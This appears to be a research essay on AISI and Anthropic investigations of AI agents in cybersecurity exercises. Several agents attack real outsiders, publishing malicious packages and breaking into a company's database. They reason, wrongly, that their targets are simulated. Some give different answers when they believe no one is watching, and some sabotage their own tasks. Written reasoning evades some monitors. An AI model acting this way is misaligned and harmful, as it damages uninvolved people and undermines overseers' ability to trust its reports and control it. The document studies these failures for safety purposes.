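With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Mythos 5 usually stopped only when they added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

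The agent therefore changed its behaviour a lot in response to a direct order but little in response to evidence of harm. In the earlier experiment on independence, instructions also changed behaviour more reliably than clues about consequences did.

One of the 16 clarifications stated that nothing in the test network used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not lead to the flag. An agent pursuing only the flag, with no regard for the maintainer, should have dropped the attack after reading this, but Mythos 5 continued. The summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, most of which continued the attack, so the agent may have been following an established plan more than working out how to get the flag. Menon and colleagues saw something similar when models took over a drifting investment portfolio.

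The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of the 25 replays that included all the clarifications. As the attack went on, the model more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. Another model, which saw only the tool calls and their results, judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the 25 replays and supported a link in one.

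All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found in the agent's reasoning supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning. The most common bad argument was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file.

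Motivated reasoning is a plausible explanation, but a model could also describe its target as acceptable to attack because it is continuing a long record of treating the target that way. Arike and colleagues distinguished between two similar explanations by keeping the portfolio and deleting the history. A similar test might work here, asking the model the same question with the facts about the maintainer but without the record of the attack.

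### Differences between models

When ten models replayed the episode, they continued the attack in 42% of runs. When a model stopped, it typically did not undo its earlier malicious actions. This is incomplete self-regulation, since an employee who realised halfway through that they were harming a stranger would be expected to stop and undo the damage.

These models had taken over an attack that was already under way. To test whether the models would start one themselves, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 new simulated challenges, each opening with a summary of failed attempts to solve it.

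| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
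| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it predicted that the attack was unlikely to work, so it might attack if the attack were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model filled its context window before reaching the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs.

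GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is the hardest to interpret. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models, but correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. The attacks still broke its instructions, though an agent that has identified its victim as fictional may act differently towards a real one.

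All eight models worked without anyone approving their actions, and their attack rates ranged from 0% to 60%, so the lack of approval wasn't enough to produce these attacks. Requiring approval in a random half of the runs would show whether its absence contributed.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer Claude models did better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. It found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a test the models hadn't trained on. This is useful evidence because Anthropic changed the training itself, but the test measured reasoning, not attacks. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected their conduct was being tested. They wrote about that possibility much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

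The improvement looks smaller in Anthropic's replication, which used a challenge that had no solution within the stated limits. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 engaged in these behaviours in about 30%. The two newer models attacked in at most 1% of AISI's challenges. Such a large difference between two tests of similar conduct is a good reason not to quote either number as a model's rate of misbehaviour.

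### What Anthropic found in its own incidents

The four incidents involved seven runs and four models.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a real security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target.
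- An internal research model checked whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and later realised its mistake. It stopped at once.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The research model decided to stop its attack, but when Anthropic reran the episode from different points, the model went on attacking in most of the reruns. The original outcome, which looks like self-regulation, may have been luck. Someone who had only that record would have judged the model much more favourably, and a single bad run could likewise lead to too harsh a judgement.

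In the Opus 4.6 case, the agent seems to have tried to stop. If a scaffold offers no way to abandon a task, what the agent does next is partly a result of the scaffold. A developer could easily remove this cause by giving agents a command that ends the run and reports why.

When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Making it clearer that the internet was real, however, barely changed Mythos 5's conduct until the evidence was unambiguous. Two agents with the same freedom can evidently do the same kind of damage for different reasons, Opus 4.7 because it misunderstood its permission and Mythos 5 because it gave too little weight to the evidence.

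### Whose goal the agents pursued

Neither investigation found signs that the agents had goals of their own. AISI believes its agent was trying to solve the challenge it had been set. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, although some of those agents had hours of internet access and stolen credentials they could have used for something else. During its incident, Mythos 5 did look for money to pay for something it needed for the exercise. This is a small example of the resource-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but the agent wasn't accumulating money for later. On Shea's view, an agent without goals of its own could still have unwanted goals that come from outside.

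The AISI agent clearly showed persistence and strategic behaviour. It kept going through a long series of failures, and its false identities could help only if the maintainer believed they were real. In the replay, it also persisted when it had written in its own summary that the attack couldn't succeed, which makes it less clear that it was single-mindedly pursuing the flag.

Mythos 5 lacked restraint, and it seems to have failed at both monitoring (noticing harm) and control (acting on what it noticed). Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its work on judging transcripts, where a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that sees the harm and acts anyway. Among replays in which models attacked, the share containing any explicit reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. But Mythos 5 could recognise the problem when asked,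 and it often attacked in situations where it had given the right answer.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 also did better when Anthropic showed them each tool result from its incident by itself, without the history. They were much more likely than the agent had been to read the result as a sign of a real system. The model could judge the situation, but the agent didn't use that ability well while working on the task. Tsui found a comparable gap when models corrected a user's arithmetic but not their own.

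A supervisor might therefore learn more by asking the agent a direct question than by reading what it volunteers, though an agent can answer correctly and still behave wrongly. The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they answered and what they did. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. If an agent's answers depend on who will read them, a company can't rely on them to show what the agent knows.

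The timing of a check probably matters too. According to XenoSpectrum, recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but agents almost never stopped once they had begun one. If that holds more widely, one check before the first irreversible step would help more than several later ones.

### When the harm would spoil the task

An agent that is generally willing to cause harm should also be willing to sabotage its own work. AISI has tested Claude models for such sabotage, including whether they continue it when it is already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

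Opus 4.7 is the same model that attacked a real company in one of Anthropic's incidents. Breaking into a system was the task in that cybersecurity exercise, whereas sabotage works against the task. This difference fits the view that the agents pursued their assigned tasks too hard and with too little care. The comparison is rough, because AISI used different scenarios and warns that models increasingly recognise its tests. A low rate of sabotage also gives little reassurance about an agent whose assigned task can itself do damage.

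### From tests to ordinary work

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and found none as serious as the four it already knew about. Dividing the seven runs in those four incidents by 481 million gives about one in 69 million, compared with 9 in 43 for Mythos 5 in AISI's test. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk in an office. In most of the transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to attack a real system, while in its test AISI asked for an attack, removed the filters and left the internet open.

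The count also depends on what people manage to find. Unusual network traffic alerted AISI to its incident, so a quieter agent might have escaped notice for longer. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, covered too few records and missed the fourth incident. Its newer monitors that look for reckless or sabotaging behaviour in a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims about being in a simulation persuaded them that nothing real was at stake. (Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour.)

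Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the agent to carry out a cyberattack and the usual filters are on. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Both are probably right about attacks on this scale, but the underlying habits may also appear outside hacking exercises. Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI's internal use of its models, in which 0.76% of the traffic showed that a model believed it was in a simulation, although the work was real. Most of those cases may be harmless, but Mythos 5 used the same mistaken belief to justify its attack.

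Logs from everyday coding, such as the Stanford logs that Transluce searched, are a better starting point for estimating frequency because researchers know how many sessions they searched. Unlike the incident reports, however, Transluce's search doesn't allow researchers to put the agent back in the same position and change one fact at a time.

Investigators can misread a case even with that ability. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September it had withdrawn this explanation and said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude had written. The records of the three runs had not changed, but Anthropic had since rerun them with different evidence and examined the models' internal activity, which outsiders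 with only a transcript usually can't do.
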